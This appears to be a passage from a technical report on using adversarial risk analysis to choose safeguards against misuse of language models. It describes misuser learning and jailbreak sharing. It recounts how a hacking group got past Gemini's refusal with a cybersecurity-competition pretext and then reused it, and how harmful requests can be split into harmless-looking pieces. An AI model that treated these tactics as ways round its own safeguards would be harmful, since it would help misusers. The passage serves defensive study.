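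Observing the same people more than once is the most useful, because it can also rule out fixed personal preferences. But this is difficult, because a developer doesn't see the criminals who choose another model, and its bans cut short the record of those who attack its own. Even with complete logs, Deshmukh and colleagues had to guess which prompts came from the same person by merging internet addresses that had sent nearly identical text. Evidence about the value of success, such as the ransoms that different gangs demand, may be easier to find.

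The developer doesn't need to know whether criminals choose imperfectly or value success differently to choose between B and C. B is better by $0.71 million if they choose imperfectly and by $0.73 million if their values vary. But the two explanations can predict different attack rates for a package that the developer has never tried. Suppose the package kept B's 50% chance of success and raised the evasion cost to $10,000. If criminals value success differently, 18% would still attack, because some of them value it very highly. If they are identical and choose imperfectly, only 5% would.

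### Putting other ways of deciding into the forecast

ARA can replace expected utility with other models of choice. In the simulation, this means changing the step that finds each attacker's best option.

For non-strategic attackers, who don't reason about the defender at all, Banks and colleagues suggest basing the forecast on past behaviour:

p_D(a) = (α_a + x_a) / Σ_a′ (α_a′ + x_a′)

Here x_a is the number of times attackers have taken action a, and α_a represents what the defender believed beforehand. Suppose 18 of the last 20 known gangs attacked and two went elsewhere. If α is 1 for both actions, the forecast probability of an attack is 19/22, or 86%. The forecast is the same under every package, so a developer that uses it assumes that its safeguards deter nobody.

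Prospect theory can push the answer either way. One simple formula for how people perceive a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

With γ = 0.6, people exaggerate small probabilities, as standard prospect theory predicts. A criminal would then treat the weaker model's 30% chance of success as 38% and expect to gain about $7,400 from it. That is more than the $7,000 from attacking under B, so even B would drive all the criminals away. With γ = 1.6, the distortion is reversed, which is the direction Abbasi and colleagues found. The 30% chance then feels like 20%, the weaker model seems worth only $4,000, and every criminal attacks under B.

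The next table shows how these assumptions affect the choice between B and C. In the mixture, 50% are careful criminals with varied values, 30% choose imperfectly and 20% attack out of habit. As in the first calculations, the losses exclude displaced harm.

| How criminals decide | Attack under B | Attack under C | Better package, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best option, identical values | 100% | 0% | C by 1.75 |
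| Best option, varied values | 63% | 19% | B by 0.73 |
| Quantal response | 63% | 19% | B by 0.71 |
| Prospect theory, γ = 0.6 | 0% | 0% | B by 3.00 |
| Prospect theory, γ = 1.6 | 100% | 0% | C by 1.75 |
| Habit | 100% | 100% | B by 2.05 |
| Mixture | 70% | 35% | B by 0.99 |

C wins only where every criminal attacks under B and none do under C. If displaced harm is counted, B wins in every row, by $1.10 million to $3.00 million, so the developer could choose B without knowing how criminals make decisions.

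Quantal response is easy to add to a simulation, but the logit formula is known to mishandle near-identical options because it counts each one separately. If the developer lists three almost identical weaker models instead of one, the formula cuts the share of criminals who attack under B from 63% to 37%, although only the length of the list has changed. The developer can avoid this by treating similar models as one option or by using a nested logit, which groups similar options.

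The noise scale also has to suit the type of misuser. A scale of $2,000 barely affects the choice of a group that expects to gain $795,000, but it makes the choice close to random for an opportunist whose best option is worth $500. Under B, 23% of opportunists would attack even though they expect to lose $800. A developer should estimate the noise separately for each type, perhaps as a share of what that type stands to gain.

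### When a harder target is more attractive

For people who probe models for amusement or status, time spent on a jailbreak may be part of the reward. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one participant told Inie and colleagues. Another described red teaming as getting a model to do something its creators did not want. That kind of fun depends on having a safeguard to defeat.

Suppose a hobbyist gets $5 worth of enjoyment from each hour of trying to break a safeguard package. Breaking a weak package takes 10 minutes and impresses nobody, so it is worth about $1. A strong package would occupy the hobbyist for 20 hours with a 5% chance of success, but being the first to break it would bring attention worth $1,000. Trying to break the strong package is worth 20 × $5 + 0.05 × $1,000 = $150, so it attracts more attempts. The developer should therefore count the hours as a benefit to this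 type of person, even though they would deter a criminal.

Hobbyists often publish the jailbreaks they find, so the amount of effort a safeguard attracts from them affects how much harm it prevents. If a new safeguard makes a jailbreak ten times as hard to find but attracts ten times as many hours of effort, the first public jailbreak will appear about as soon as before, and criminals will be able to copy it then.

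People who prefer harder targets can still be maximising expected utility. The attacker's utility function, u_A(d, a, s), includes the defence d, so it can give a higher value to beating a stronger one. But the developer could explain almost any behaviour afterwards by inventing a suitable utility function, so it should write down each type's utilities in advance and use them to make predictions that could fail. For example, if it thinks hobbyists enjoy a challenge, it should predict that they will make more attempts after it announces a stronger safeguard. If they make fewer, the developer has misunderstood what they want.

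## What misusers know and how they learn

Misusers can respond only to what they know or believe about a package of safeguards. The sequential model assumes that the attacker sees the defence before acting, but someone using a language model sees only parts of it:

| Feature of the package | When a misuser finds out about it |
|---|---|
| Published rules and ID requirements | Before starting |
| A refusal, or a switch to a weaker model | After each request |
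| Delays caused by extra checks | After each request, though a slow answer may just mean a busy server |
| The score at which a classifier blocks a request | Never directly, though refusals give clues |
| Monitoring of the account | Often only when a ban arrives |
| The chance of a ban or a report to the police | Never directly, though other people's experiences give clues |

Published statistics are less useful to misusers than they seem. Anthropic reported 11.4 million bans in six months, but a misuser can't work out their own risk from that figure without knowing how many misusers kept their accounts.

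Misusers also differ in how much they know. A gang that has lost 20 accounts knows roughly how quickly the developer bans people, while a first-time fraudster has to guess.

### Perceived risk and actual risk

Misusers decide whether to attack based on their own estimates of the risk, so a safeguard deters them only as much as they believe it works.

Suppose an opportunist values success at $2,000, expects a 30% chance of it and would spend $100 trying. Ignoring any risk of punishment, the attempt is worth $500. If a report to the police would cost the opportunist $5,000, the attempt is worthwhile as long as they think the chance of a report is below 10%.

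Now suppose there are 1,000 such people, and their estimates of that chance are spread evenly between 0% and 20%. Half of them will try. If the actual chance is 5%, the developer reports 25 people. If it secretly doubles its monitoring, so that the actual chance is 10%, the same 500 people try and it reports 50. The extra monitoring may cut some attacks short, but it deters nobody. If the developer also announces the change, and everyone's estimate rises by five percentage points, only 250 people try and it reports 25.

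Attempts have halved, but the number of reports is the same at the end as at the start, so a developer that judged its monitoring by how many people it caught would conclude that the announcement had achieved nothing. In the simulation, the developer should draw each misuser's perceived risk separately from the actual risk, and should usually set the two closer together for experienced misusers than for beginners.

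### Learning from a refusal

Misusers can also learn about safeguards by testing them. In a November 2025 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a China-linked hacking group that asked Gemini, Google's AI model, to find weaknesses in a system the group had already broken into. Gemini declined. The group then said it was taking part in a cybersecurity competition, and Gemini provided information the group could use against the system. Google thinks the group learned from this exchange, because the group later used the same pretext when asking for help with phishing and other attacks.

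The refusal was useful to the group. Gemini had refused a request without the pretext and answered one with it, which suggested that the stated purpose made the difference. Each later request took less effort, because the group no longer had to search for a pretext.

An Iranian state-sponsored group also met refusals and tried pretexts such as a university project. But it asked for help with a script that contained its control server's address and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt its campaign. So the developer also learns from a misuser who keeps trying. Google disabled both groups' accounts and other assets and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

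These two cases can't show how often misusers learn this way. The developer can't simply block the pretext because, as Google points out, the same requests would be harmless coming from a real contestant.

A simple model shows how a misuser might learn from refusals. Suppose the misuser thinks the safeguards are either weak, so that each try has a 20% chance of working, or strong, so that each try has a 1% chance. If w is the probability they give to weak safeguards at the start, their probability after n refusals is

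w_n = w · 0.8^n / [w · 0.8^n + (1 − w) · 0.99^n]

and they think the next try will work with probability

p_n = 0.2 · w_n + 0.01 · (1 − w_n)

Suppose success is worth $500 and each try costs $25 in time and risk. Another try is worthwhile if p_n is above 5%. For a misuser who starts with w at 50%:

| Refusals so far | Belief that the safeguards are weak | Chance that the next try works | Expected gain from the next try |
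|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% | $27.50 |
| 2 | 40% | 8.5% | $17.53 |
| 4 | 30% | 6.7% | $8.40 |
| 6 | 22% | 5.1% | $0.69 |
| 7 | 18% | 4.5% | −$2.55 |

The misuser should stop after seven refusals, because each further refusal would lower the chance of success again. The chance that at least one of the seven tries works is 79% if the safeguards are weak and 7% if they are strong.

A misuser who starts out 90% sure that the safeguards are weak does best to try up to 17 times, which gives a 16% chance in total of getting past strong safeguards. One who starts out only 10% sure does best not to try at all. The safeguards are the same in both cases, so the difference in harm comes entirely from their reputation. Differences in how long misusers persist can therefore come from their beliefs about the safeguards rather than from their temperament.

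The rule changes if a successful disguise also works on later requests, as the China-linked group's did. Suppose this makes the first success worth $5,000 instead of $500. Even a misuser certain the safeguards are strong then expects to gain 0.01 × $5,000 = $50 from a try that costs $25, so no number of refusals would make them stop. The developer would have to raise the cost of each try, for example by banning accounts sooner, or patch the disguise so quickly that it is worth much less.

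### When one discovery helps everyone

In practice, people share jailbreaks, though this section has so far treated each misuser as searching alone. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes how someone discovers a jailbreak and passes it on, and many others adopt it. One of the paper's sources was JailbreakChat, a website where people uploaded universal jailbreaks and voted on which ones worked.

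A safeguard can get weaker even when nobody changes it. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month, and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, as newer ones came into use. The data are old, and they sampled the JailbreakChat entries in proportion to votes, so those entries reflect popularity on one website rather than use by criminals.

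Criminals also buy AI tools on an underground market, which had matured in 2025 according to Google's November 2025 report. Many of the tools came in a free version with advertisements and a paid subscription with more features. Jailbreaks can also keep working on later models, as one did, unchanged, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Timm and colleagues found that automated search can produce new jailbreaks for some models with few resources.

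A shared jailbreak can bring back misusers whom the safeguards had deterred. In the worked example with fixed values, opportunists stayed away from package B because an attack had only a 10% chance of success and cost $1,000. If someone published a jailbreak that gave anyone a 70% chance for $50, an opportunist would expect to gain $1,350 from an attack, compared with $500 from the weaker model. All 900 would then attack and do $3.15 million of harm in a year. The skilled criminals would use the jailbreak too, and their harm would rise from $4.75 million to $6.65 million. The well-resourced groups would keep their own methods, which work 80% of the time.

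Sharing also makes the harm vary more from year to year, even if the average stays the same. Suppose 100 groups each make one attempt a year and each success does $1 million of harm. If every attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the average harm is $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of $3 million.

Now suppose that in one year out of 10 a jailbreak spreads to everyone and each attempt has a 55% chance of success, while in the other years the chance is 5%. The average chance is still 10% and the average harm still $10 million. But the standard deviation of annual harm is now about $15 million, and the chance of more than $20 million of harm in a year rises from under 0.1% to about 10%.

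For n groups whose chance of success p changes from year to year but is the same for all of them within a year, the variance of the number of successes is

n · E[p(1 − p)] + n² · Var(p)

The first term is ordinary luck, which largely averages out across many groups. The second comes from the shared jailbreak and doesn't average out. With 10,000 groups, the standard deviation would be 3% of the average if the groups were independent, and 150% if they shared jailbreaks in this way.

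In nine years out of 10, the developer would also see less harm than the true average. It would typically see about $5 million, half that average, and might conclude that it could relax its safeguards.

If the developer's loss is the sum of the harms, this extra variation doesn't affect which package has the lowest expected loss. It matters if a bad year causes more than proportional damage, for example by overwhelming the police or leading a government to intervene. The export controls of June 2026 followed the report of a single jailbreak and applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees (Siddiqui 2026, *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI models*).

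To include jailbreak sharing in the simulation, the developer should first randomly draw whether a public jailbreak exists that year, then model how every misuser responds. Drawing the chance of success separately for each misuser would make the range of outcomes misleadingly narrow.

### Harm spread over many requests

A misuser may not need a jailbreak if they can divide harmful work into requests that each look harmless. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) mention people who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. Requests for help with a cover letter or an interview question are unremarkable, so a safeguard that assessed each request separately had little basis for flagging them.

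Brown and colleagues measured how much dividing up questions helps misusers, using 50 difficult biology questions that well-protected models refused and weak models got wrong. GPT-5, a 2025 model, gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly. Conventional jailbreaks raised this to at most 18.7%, and dividing up the questions raised it to 50.6%. Dividing them up had no such advantage on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where conventional jailbreaks already worked more than 80% of the time. A developer that only improves its defences against jailbreaks may therefore push misusers towards dividing up their requests.

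La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reflections and Fragments* that a safeguard with no memory can't fully solve this problem. The same question might be a harmless step in a student's project or the last missing piece of someone else's harmful plan. A safeguard that sees only this question has to treat both people alike, so it must either risk completing the plan or refuse the student. Remembering the last 10 messages doesn't help if the message that reveals the plan came earlier. They also show that a safeguard can do better by keeping a running summary of everything relevant to safety, but the number of different summaries that a perfect version needs can grow exponentially.

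Combining evidence over time can make misusers much easier to identify. Suppose one user in 10,000 is a misuser, and misusers are twice as likely as others to send a certain kind of request. After one such request, the chance that the sender is a misuser is 0.02%. If each further request is independent evidence, the chance rises to about 9% after 10 requests and 99% after 20. But if the misuser spreads 10 requests evenly over five accounts that the developer can't link, the chance for each account is only 0.04%.

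Brown and colleagues found that tracking each user's requests showed promise, though they note that misusers may switch accounts. Identity checks make it harder to open several accounts, so they are more useful to a developer that tracks requests this way.

### Game models of jailbreaking

Several researchers have modelled jailbreaking as a game. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) treats a conversation as a series of rounds in which the defender commits to a response and the attacker then chooses the next prompt. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who disguises a harmful aim and a defender who can guard against only some of the disguises. La Malfa and colleagues also model their problem as a game.

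| Model | What the attacker knows | What a failed try costs the attacker | Attackers in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Zhu | The whole conversation so far | Nothing | Automated search |
| Wu and colleagues, basic version | The defence's weakest point for each aim | Nothing | Automated attacks |
| La Malfa and colleagues | Their own aim and the whole conversation | Nothing | Language models trained against a defender |

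Attackers in these models lose nothing when they fail, so they have no reason to give up or go elsewhere. The misuser in the earlier example would not have stopped after seven refusals if trying again had no downside. The models are therefore useful for finding weaknesses but not for forecasting how many people a safeguard will deter. None of the three tests used real misusers, so the tests also provide no evidence of how such people learn.

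Han and Zhu's defence simulates nearby attacks in advance and blocks prompts that resemble the successful ones. With 100 queries and the stronger of their two search methods, it reduced the number of successful jailbreaks by 20% to 62% on four models. On DeepSeek-V3 with 200 queries, the average number of successes fell from 79 to 39. Someone who needed only one working jailbreak would still have had many, though a real attacker might have lost the account long before the 200th query.

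Another weakness of Han and Zhu's scoring is that the defender loses one point for a jailbreak and nothing for blocking a conversation, so it could get a perfect score by refusing everyone. La Malfa and colleagues prove that the same is true of any such game that counts only safety. They instead look for the most helpful defender among those that never allow harm. ARA avoids the problem because its loss function includes false refusals.

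In La Malfa and colleagues' game, the defender is unsure of the attacker's aim, which brings it closer to ARA than the other two. But their guarantees have to hold for the worst possible type, so they don't depend on how common each type is. In an appendix, they discuss a Bayesian version that assigns probabilities to the types. A developer using ARA could include their all-knowing attacker as one type in F and give it a realistic probability.

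### Secrecy or publicity

Wu and colleagues make a strong theoretical case for hiding a defence's weak points. Suppose there are 10 equally likely harmful aims, each with 100 possible disguises, and the defender can fully guard only five of the 1,000 combinations. If guarding against one disguise gives no protection against the others, an attacker who knows the weakest points succeeds 99.5% of the time. A defender who can trick the attacker into using one particular disguise for each aim can guard five of those 10 combinations, which cuts the attacker's success rate to 50%.

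The trick is to appear to accept harmful requests while giving useless answers. It would work less well against misusers who check the answers. It could also do far more damage than a refusal when the developer mistakes a legitimate user for a misuser, because a researcher who receives a false answer may act on it. The assumption that protection against one disguise never carries over to another is pessimistic, since developers train classifiers to recognise attacks they haven't seen before.

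Publicity deters misusers better than secrecy does. A developer can get some of the benefits of both by publishing what happens to people it catches, and roughly how often it catches them, while hiding details that would help misusers avoid detection. Airport patrols designed with security games work similarly, because attackers may know how often guards visit each terminal but not where the guards will be today. Kim and colleagues recommend randomised checks for AI oversight too, since attackers can exploit a predictable pattern even if only part of it leaks.

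Suppose a developer has enough staff to review one-fifth of suspicious accounts. If it always reviews the same kinds of account and misusers find out which, they will use the others and face no risk of review. If it picks accounts at random and announces this, every misuser faces a 20% chance of review. The opportunists in the earlier example would all stay away if they believed the announcement and expected each review to end in a report to the police.

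Strong visible defences may also change which types of misuser remain. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (Varshney and Wu, 2026) models attacks on 6G mobile networks as a game. In that game, better detection reduced the number of attacker types who could profit from known methods from four out of 10 to none, and raised what an attacker would pay for a new way in by 36%. The parameters are invented, so the size of these effects can't be applied to language models. But a misuser of a language model also gains more from a new jailbreak when the old ones no longer work.

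A developer that announces more monitoring than it does can deter some misusers, but others may come to doubt the claim. Suppose it says each attempt has a 20% chance of being reported but never reports anyone. An opportunist who is 80% sure the claim is true sees a 16% risk, which is above the 10% limit, so they stay away and never discover the bluff. A bolder misuser who starts with the same belief but makes 10 attempts without punishment will be only 30% sure, and will see a 6% risk. If the bolder misuser tells opportunists about this and they believe it, they will start attacking too. The developer may then find it harder to deter them with a true announcement.

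## Testing the choice and revising it after release

A small error in one estimate can change which package comes out best in an ARA calculation. Before release, the developer should find out which errors would change the choice. It can then revise its estimates after release, using evidence from real accounts and attacks.

### Which estimates can change the choice

In a sensitivity analysis, the developer changes one input at a time and looks for the value at which the preferred package changes. In the worked example with varied criminals and no displaced harm, package B (classifiers) beat package C (B plus identity checks and bans) by $0.73 million. The two packages tie at these values:

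| Input | Estimate | Value at which B and C tie | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups' chance of success under C | 72% | 70.5% | −2% |
| Yearly cost of C | $9 million | $8.27 million | −8% |
| Harm from each success by a group | $10 million | $11.8 million | +18% |
| Harm from each success by a criminal | $100,000 | $132,000 | +32% |
| Spread of criminals' values (log standard deviation) | 1 | 0.63 | −37% |
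| Criminals' median value of success | $20,000 | None | – |

The last row is the most surprising. If the spread stays the same, B wins whatever the median is. When the median is low, B already deters most criminals, and when it is high, C fails to deter many of them. B's lead is smallest, about $0.5 million, when the median is around $32,000.

Changing one input at a time can miss combinations that would alter the choice. B would still be the best choice if C cost 5% less, or if the groups did 10% more harm. If both were true, C would be better by about $0.1 million.

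The attack forecast needs a broader test because it depends on everything the developer believes about misusers. *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Sequential Games* (2019) calls this forecast the most contentious input. The paper recommends repeating the analysis for a range of attacker utilities and beliefs, then estimating the maximum regret. Regret is how much more the developer loses with its chosen package than it would have lost with the best package for those utilities and beliefs. Across the seven earlier assumptions about how criminals decide, the largest regret is $1.75 million for B and $3.00 million for C.

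Once the developer knows which inputs matter, it can work out how much to pay to learn more about them. Suppose it thinks the groups' chance of success under C is equally likely to be 68% or 76%. If it is 68%, C is better by $1.27 million, and if it is 76%, B is better by $2.73 million. Without further evidence, the developer should choose B. A test that revealed the true figure would have a 50% chance of showing that C is better, so the test is worth 0.5 × $1.27 million, or about $640,000 a year.

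Real tests are sometimes wrong. If the test gave the right answer 80% of the time, it would be worth only about $240,000. If it were right less than 68% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the developer should choose B whatever the result.

As Brown and Cox (2011) point out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, information that can't change a decision has no value, even if it makes predictions more accurate. If the developer was sure that the criminals' values had the assumed spread, it would therefore waste money on a study of their median value.

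The answer is different if all the criminals share one value that the developer doesn't know. The forecast is the same as before, but there is a 44% chance that the value is in the range where everyone attacks under B and nobody does under C. In that range C is better by $1.75 million, so learning the value would be worth about $770,000 a year. To estimate what the research is worth, the developer first has to decide whether it is unsure about how criminals differ or about a value they share.

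### Planning for the worst

A developer that distrusts its probabilities can choose a package without them. It can use worst-case planning and pick the package with the smallest worst-case loss, or use minimax regret and pick the one with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose the developer knows only that between zero and 10 well-resourced groups will attack. Keeping the other figures from the worked example, the losses are:

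| Number of groups | Loss under B, $ million | Loss under C, $ million | Better package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.97 | 9.70 | B by 4.73 |
| 10 | 84.97 | 81.70 | C by 3.27 |

Worst-case planning favours C, because C loses less if there are 10 groups. Minimax regret favours B, because a developer that wrongly chose B would lose at most an extra $3.27 million, compared with $4.73 million for C. ARA favours B if the developer's forecast averages fewer than 5.9 groups.

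Worst-case planning requires the least information because it uses only the top of the range. It is too cautious when the worst case is very unlikely. Raising the upper limit from five groups to six would switch the choice from B to C, even if nobody thought a sixth group was at all likely. A developer that applied worst-case planning literally would often withhold its model, because someone can usually imagine a disaster larger than the model's benefits.

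Minimax regret counts the losses from unnecessary safeguards, so it is less prone to this problem. But it still gives an extreme case the same weight however unlikely that case is. With an upper limit of 12 groups instead of 10, it would also lead to C. Adding another package to the list can also change which package is selected, even if nobody would choose the added one.

Robust versions of ARA fall between these approaches. The developer uses probabilities but considers a set of plausible forecasts instead of one, because it can't estimate them precisely. Suppose its experts agree that the average number of groups is between four and seven. At seven, C's expected loss is $0.87 million lower than B's, while at four, B's is $1.53 million lower than C's. A developer that minimises its worst expected loss should choose C, and one that minimises its maximum regret should choose B. Robust ARA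 is too cautious when the set includes forecasts that nobody has good reason to believe.

Ordinary ARA already hedges to some extent. Banks and colleagues report that its solutions tend to be more robust than Nash equilibria, because game theorists typically use single estimates of the attacker's goals and beliefs, while ARA averages over many. This protects a developer against the uncertainty it included in F, but not against possibilities it left out.

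A developer can also run several methods on its own problem and see where their results differ. Merrick and Parnell (2011) did this for counterterrorism in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applying event trees, decision trees, game theory and combined methods to the screening of shipping containers for radioactive material.

### Insurance against the wrong attacker model

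Rahman and colleagues used simulations to test whether a defender can guard against being wrong about how attackers choose. The defender tries to catch an attacker by placing a decoy in a computer network. The attacker knows how likely each machine is to be a decoy, but not which one is. The networks had 8 or 16 machines with published software flaws, including Log4Shell.

Defences designed for quantal response beat the standard defence, which assumes an attacker who never makes mistakes, in all 144 cases. The cases covered every combination of six assumed levels of rationality, six true levels, two networks and two ways of scoring the flaws.

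The advantage varied widely. On the larger network with the newer scoring, the standard defence lost about 77.4 points and the quantal defence lost 0.19 fewer on average, or about a quarter of 1%. With the older scoring, the standard calculation predicted a loss of 63 points, but simulated attackers inflicted about 80. The prediction was too low because it assumed that attackers break ties in the defender's favour, and some of the tied machines were much more valuable to the defender than others.

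The paper's headline gains of 46% to 175% come from 25 other versions of the larger game, which used their own payoff scales. Those gains are hard to reconcile with a margin of a fraction of a point, so a developer should not expect improvements that large from changing its attacker model.

A more demanding test used attackers who didn't follow the quantal formula. Rahman and colleagues fixed one quantal defence and tried it against 18 kinds of attacker, including some who settled for any good enough target. It beat the standard defence against 12 of them, roughly tied against two and lost narrowly to four. The losses, of 0.12 to 0.24 points, came against attackers who usually or always picked a single best target. Against attackers who broke ties in the way that hurt the defender most, the quantal defence gained up to 1.08 points over the standard defence, so in this game protection against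 them required only small losses against others.

Planning for all six levels of rationality at once improved the average result by only 0.03 points over a single moderate guess. This suggests that a defender gains most by allowing for some mistakes by attackers, and much less by estimating exactly how many they make.

Although the simulated attackers made one choice and never learned, and both networks used the same eight flaws, a developer can still use the test for near-ties. The developer should find any type of misuser whose two best options are almost equally good, then recalculate the developer's loss with that type taking its second-best option. In the worked example with fixed values, the only near-tie is the criminals' choice under B between attacking and using the weaker model. If they switched, B's loss would fall from $46.75 million to $42.00 million, so this near-tie is not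 a reason to avoid B.

### The case against forecasting attackers

Brown and Cox doubt that defenders can usefully put probabilities on attackers' choices. They criticize a formula associated with the US Department of Homeland Security, which multiplies the probability of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences. They argue that this approach works for earthquakes and reactor failures but not for attacks by people who can study the defender.

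In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns of the ranking and chooses the middle attack, avoiding the top two because the defender may have prepared for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work. The ranking turns out wrong because the attacker knew about it. Another attacker, unsure what will work, tries whatever the experts consider most likely to succeed, so any ranking would prove correct, even a random one.

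ARA avoids part of this problem because its forecast already includes how misusers will respond to the safeguards. In the sequential game, misusers see the safeguards but not the developer's forecast. The objection applies more strongly if the forecast leaks, or if misusers can infer it from the safeguards the developer chose.

Attackers can also do their own research. Suppose an attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. Concentrating on B seems sensible because it looks like the attacker's better option.

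But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, in which case the attacker will try A. Concentrating on B would save 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against both plans would save 576,000. An ARA analyst who knew about the research would forecast this correctly, and Brown and Cox accept that defenders can model what attackers might learn. The forecast can go wrong when the defender doesn't know what research is possible.

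For that situation they recommend robust optimisation, choosing the defence that does best under the least favourable of the plausible probabilities. The attacker might be able to research B, both plans or neither. Protecting against both plans leads to at most 144,000 expected deaths in these three cases, compared with up to 342,000 if the defender concentrates on B. But if the attacker can't do useful research, protecting against both leads to 120,000 expected deaths instead of 60,000.

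Well-informed attackers can succeed more often overall even if they attack less. Brown and Cox also suggest that such attackers may be less dangerous, because they will abandon plans that they discover won't work. But in their example, an attacker who can research both plans attacks 72% of the time and succeeds each time, whereas an uninformed attacker always attacks and succeeds 60% of the time. Likewise, misusers who test their jailbreaks first could make fewer attempts on a developer's model and still do more harm.

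Their most useful warning for developers concerns averages over different kinds of attacker:

| Share of attacks that succeeded | Attack type A | Attack type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B attacks work about twice as well as type A for both kinds of attacker. Type A has a higher overall success rate only because elite attackers nearly always used it. A defender who saw only the bottom row would strengthen its defences against type A, and if that drove elite attackers to type B, more attacks would succeed. A developer that ranks jailbreaks by their overall success rate could make the same mistake, which is a good reason to estimate success separately for each type of misuser.

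Multiplying averages can also mislead when attacks and successes rise together, as Cox argued in 2008. Suppose fraudsters attack a model in half of all weeks, at random, and succeed half the time, which gives a 25% chance of a successful attack in any week. Hackers attack only when a jailbreak is public, which happens in half of all weeks. In those weeks they have an 80% chance of attacking and an 80% chance of success if they do. Multiplying their average rates gives 40% × 40% = 16%, but the true figure is 32%. The formula therefore ranks fraud above hacking, even though a successful hacking attack is more likely. The simulation described earlier avoids this error because it first draws whether a jailbreak is public.

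In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), a reply to a critic, Brown and Cox add that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have. They cite research by Philip Tetlock in which, on their reading, experts' probabilities for political events were slightly less useful than random guesses. They also describe a US programme for predicting international crises that aimed for 80% accuracy. Its researchers found they could nearly reach that target with simple models that mostly assumed the recent past would continue, but such models miss every new conflict. A developer that forecast next month's attacks from last month's could look just as accurate until someone published a universal jailbreak.

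In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Alexander Gutfraind and Vicki Bier argue that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a language model or assign each item a probability, especially when adversaries adapt. They therefore offer a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from other fields, most of which require no probabilities. For example, an engineer might build several layers of defence, design a system to hand over to a human when something unusual happens, or set up decoys for attackers.

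Much of this advice is useful for drawing up the list of packages. When researchers compared the catalogue with an existing system built on a language model, they judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project. But that project aimed to reduce false answers, not stop attackers. Gutfraind and Bier acknowledge that overlapping safety systems can add cost and create new ways to fail, and that probabilistic methods may be more cost-effective once more data are available.

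A catalogue doesn't show how much a developer should spend on each strategy, and any decision about spending implies a judgement about probabilities. Suppose a developer pays an extra $7 million a year for C only because it would halve the chance of a $1 billion disaster. It is acting as though the chance without C is above 1.4% a year, while a developer that refuses to pay is acting as though it is lower. *Terror, Security, and Money*, a book on US security spending after the attacks of September 2001, similarly argues that spending should be judged by whether the gain in safety is worth the money, since almost any measure makes people safer.

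This reply shows that developers can't avoid such judgements, but it doesn't make the judgements accurate. Robust methods also require them, because someone has to decide which probabilities are plausible enough to include. The sensible compromise is to write the probabilities down, find out which of them could change the choice, and use a robust method for those that nobody can estimate well.

### Judging a suspicious account

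After release, the developer can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about individual accounts. Suppose one account in 100,000 is malicious. During a month, a classifier flags 95% of malicious accounts and 0.5% of the others. A flag is therefore 190 times as likely for a malicious account, so each flag multiplies the odds that the account is malicious by 190:

| Months with a flag | Chance that the account is malicious | Malicious accounts among 10 million | Legitimate accounts among 10 million |
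|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before any evidence) | 0.001% | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| 1 out of 1 | 0.19% | 95 | 50,000 |
| 2 out of 2 | 26.5% | 90 | 250 |
| 3 out of 3 | 98.6% | 86 | 1 |

One flag is very weak evidence that an account is malicious. Three are almost conclusive, but only if one flag doesn't make another more likely among legitimate users or among misusers. Flags are not independent in this way when a biologist keeps asking about biology. Suppose 1% of legitimate users are biologists who each have a 50% chance of a flag every month, and no other legitimate user is ever flagged. The overall rate for legitimate users is still 0.5% a month, but after three months about 12,500 biologists have three flags, along with 86 misusers. The chance that an account with three flags is malicious is then 0.7%, not the 98.6% calculated by assuming independence.

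Assuming that flags are independent could lead the developer to ban the wrong people. If a wrongful ban does $1,000 of harm and a misuser who keeps an account does $100,000, a ban is worthwhile when the chance of malice is above about 1%. A developer that assumed independence would ban accounts after two flags, but if 1% of users are biologists, even three flags would not justify a ban.

More flags of the same kind can't solve this problem quickly, because each one only shows again that the user works on biology. Different kinds of evidence, such as a verified job at a laboratory or a purchase made with a stolen card, are more useful. The developer should also review a sample of accounts with several flags to estimate how often flags repeat for legitimate users.

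### When detected attacks fall

The developer also has to revise its beliefs about the whole population of misusers, and the number of attacks it detects can mislead it. Suppose it used to detect 190 of 200 attacks a month. It then introduces a new safeguard, and the number detected falls to 95. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Attacks on the developer's model | Detected | Undetected | Attacks moved elsewhere |
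|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 200 | 190 | 10 | 0 |
| Deterrence | 100 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Displacement | 100 | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Better evasion | 200 | 95 | 105 | 0 |

If misusers gave up, the safeguard has done what the developer wanted. If they moved to another model, it may have achieved much less. If they learned to avoid detection, more than ten times as many attacks now go unnoticed, and the developer might relax its safeguards when it most needs them.

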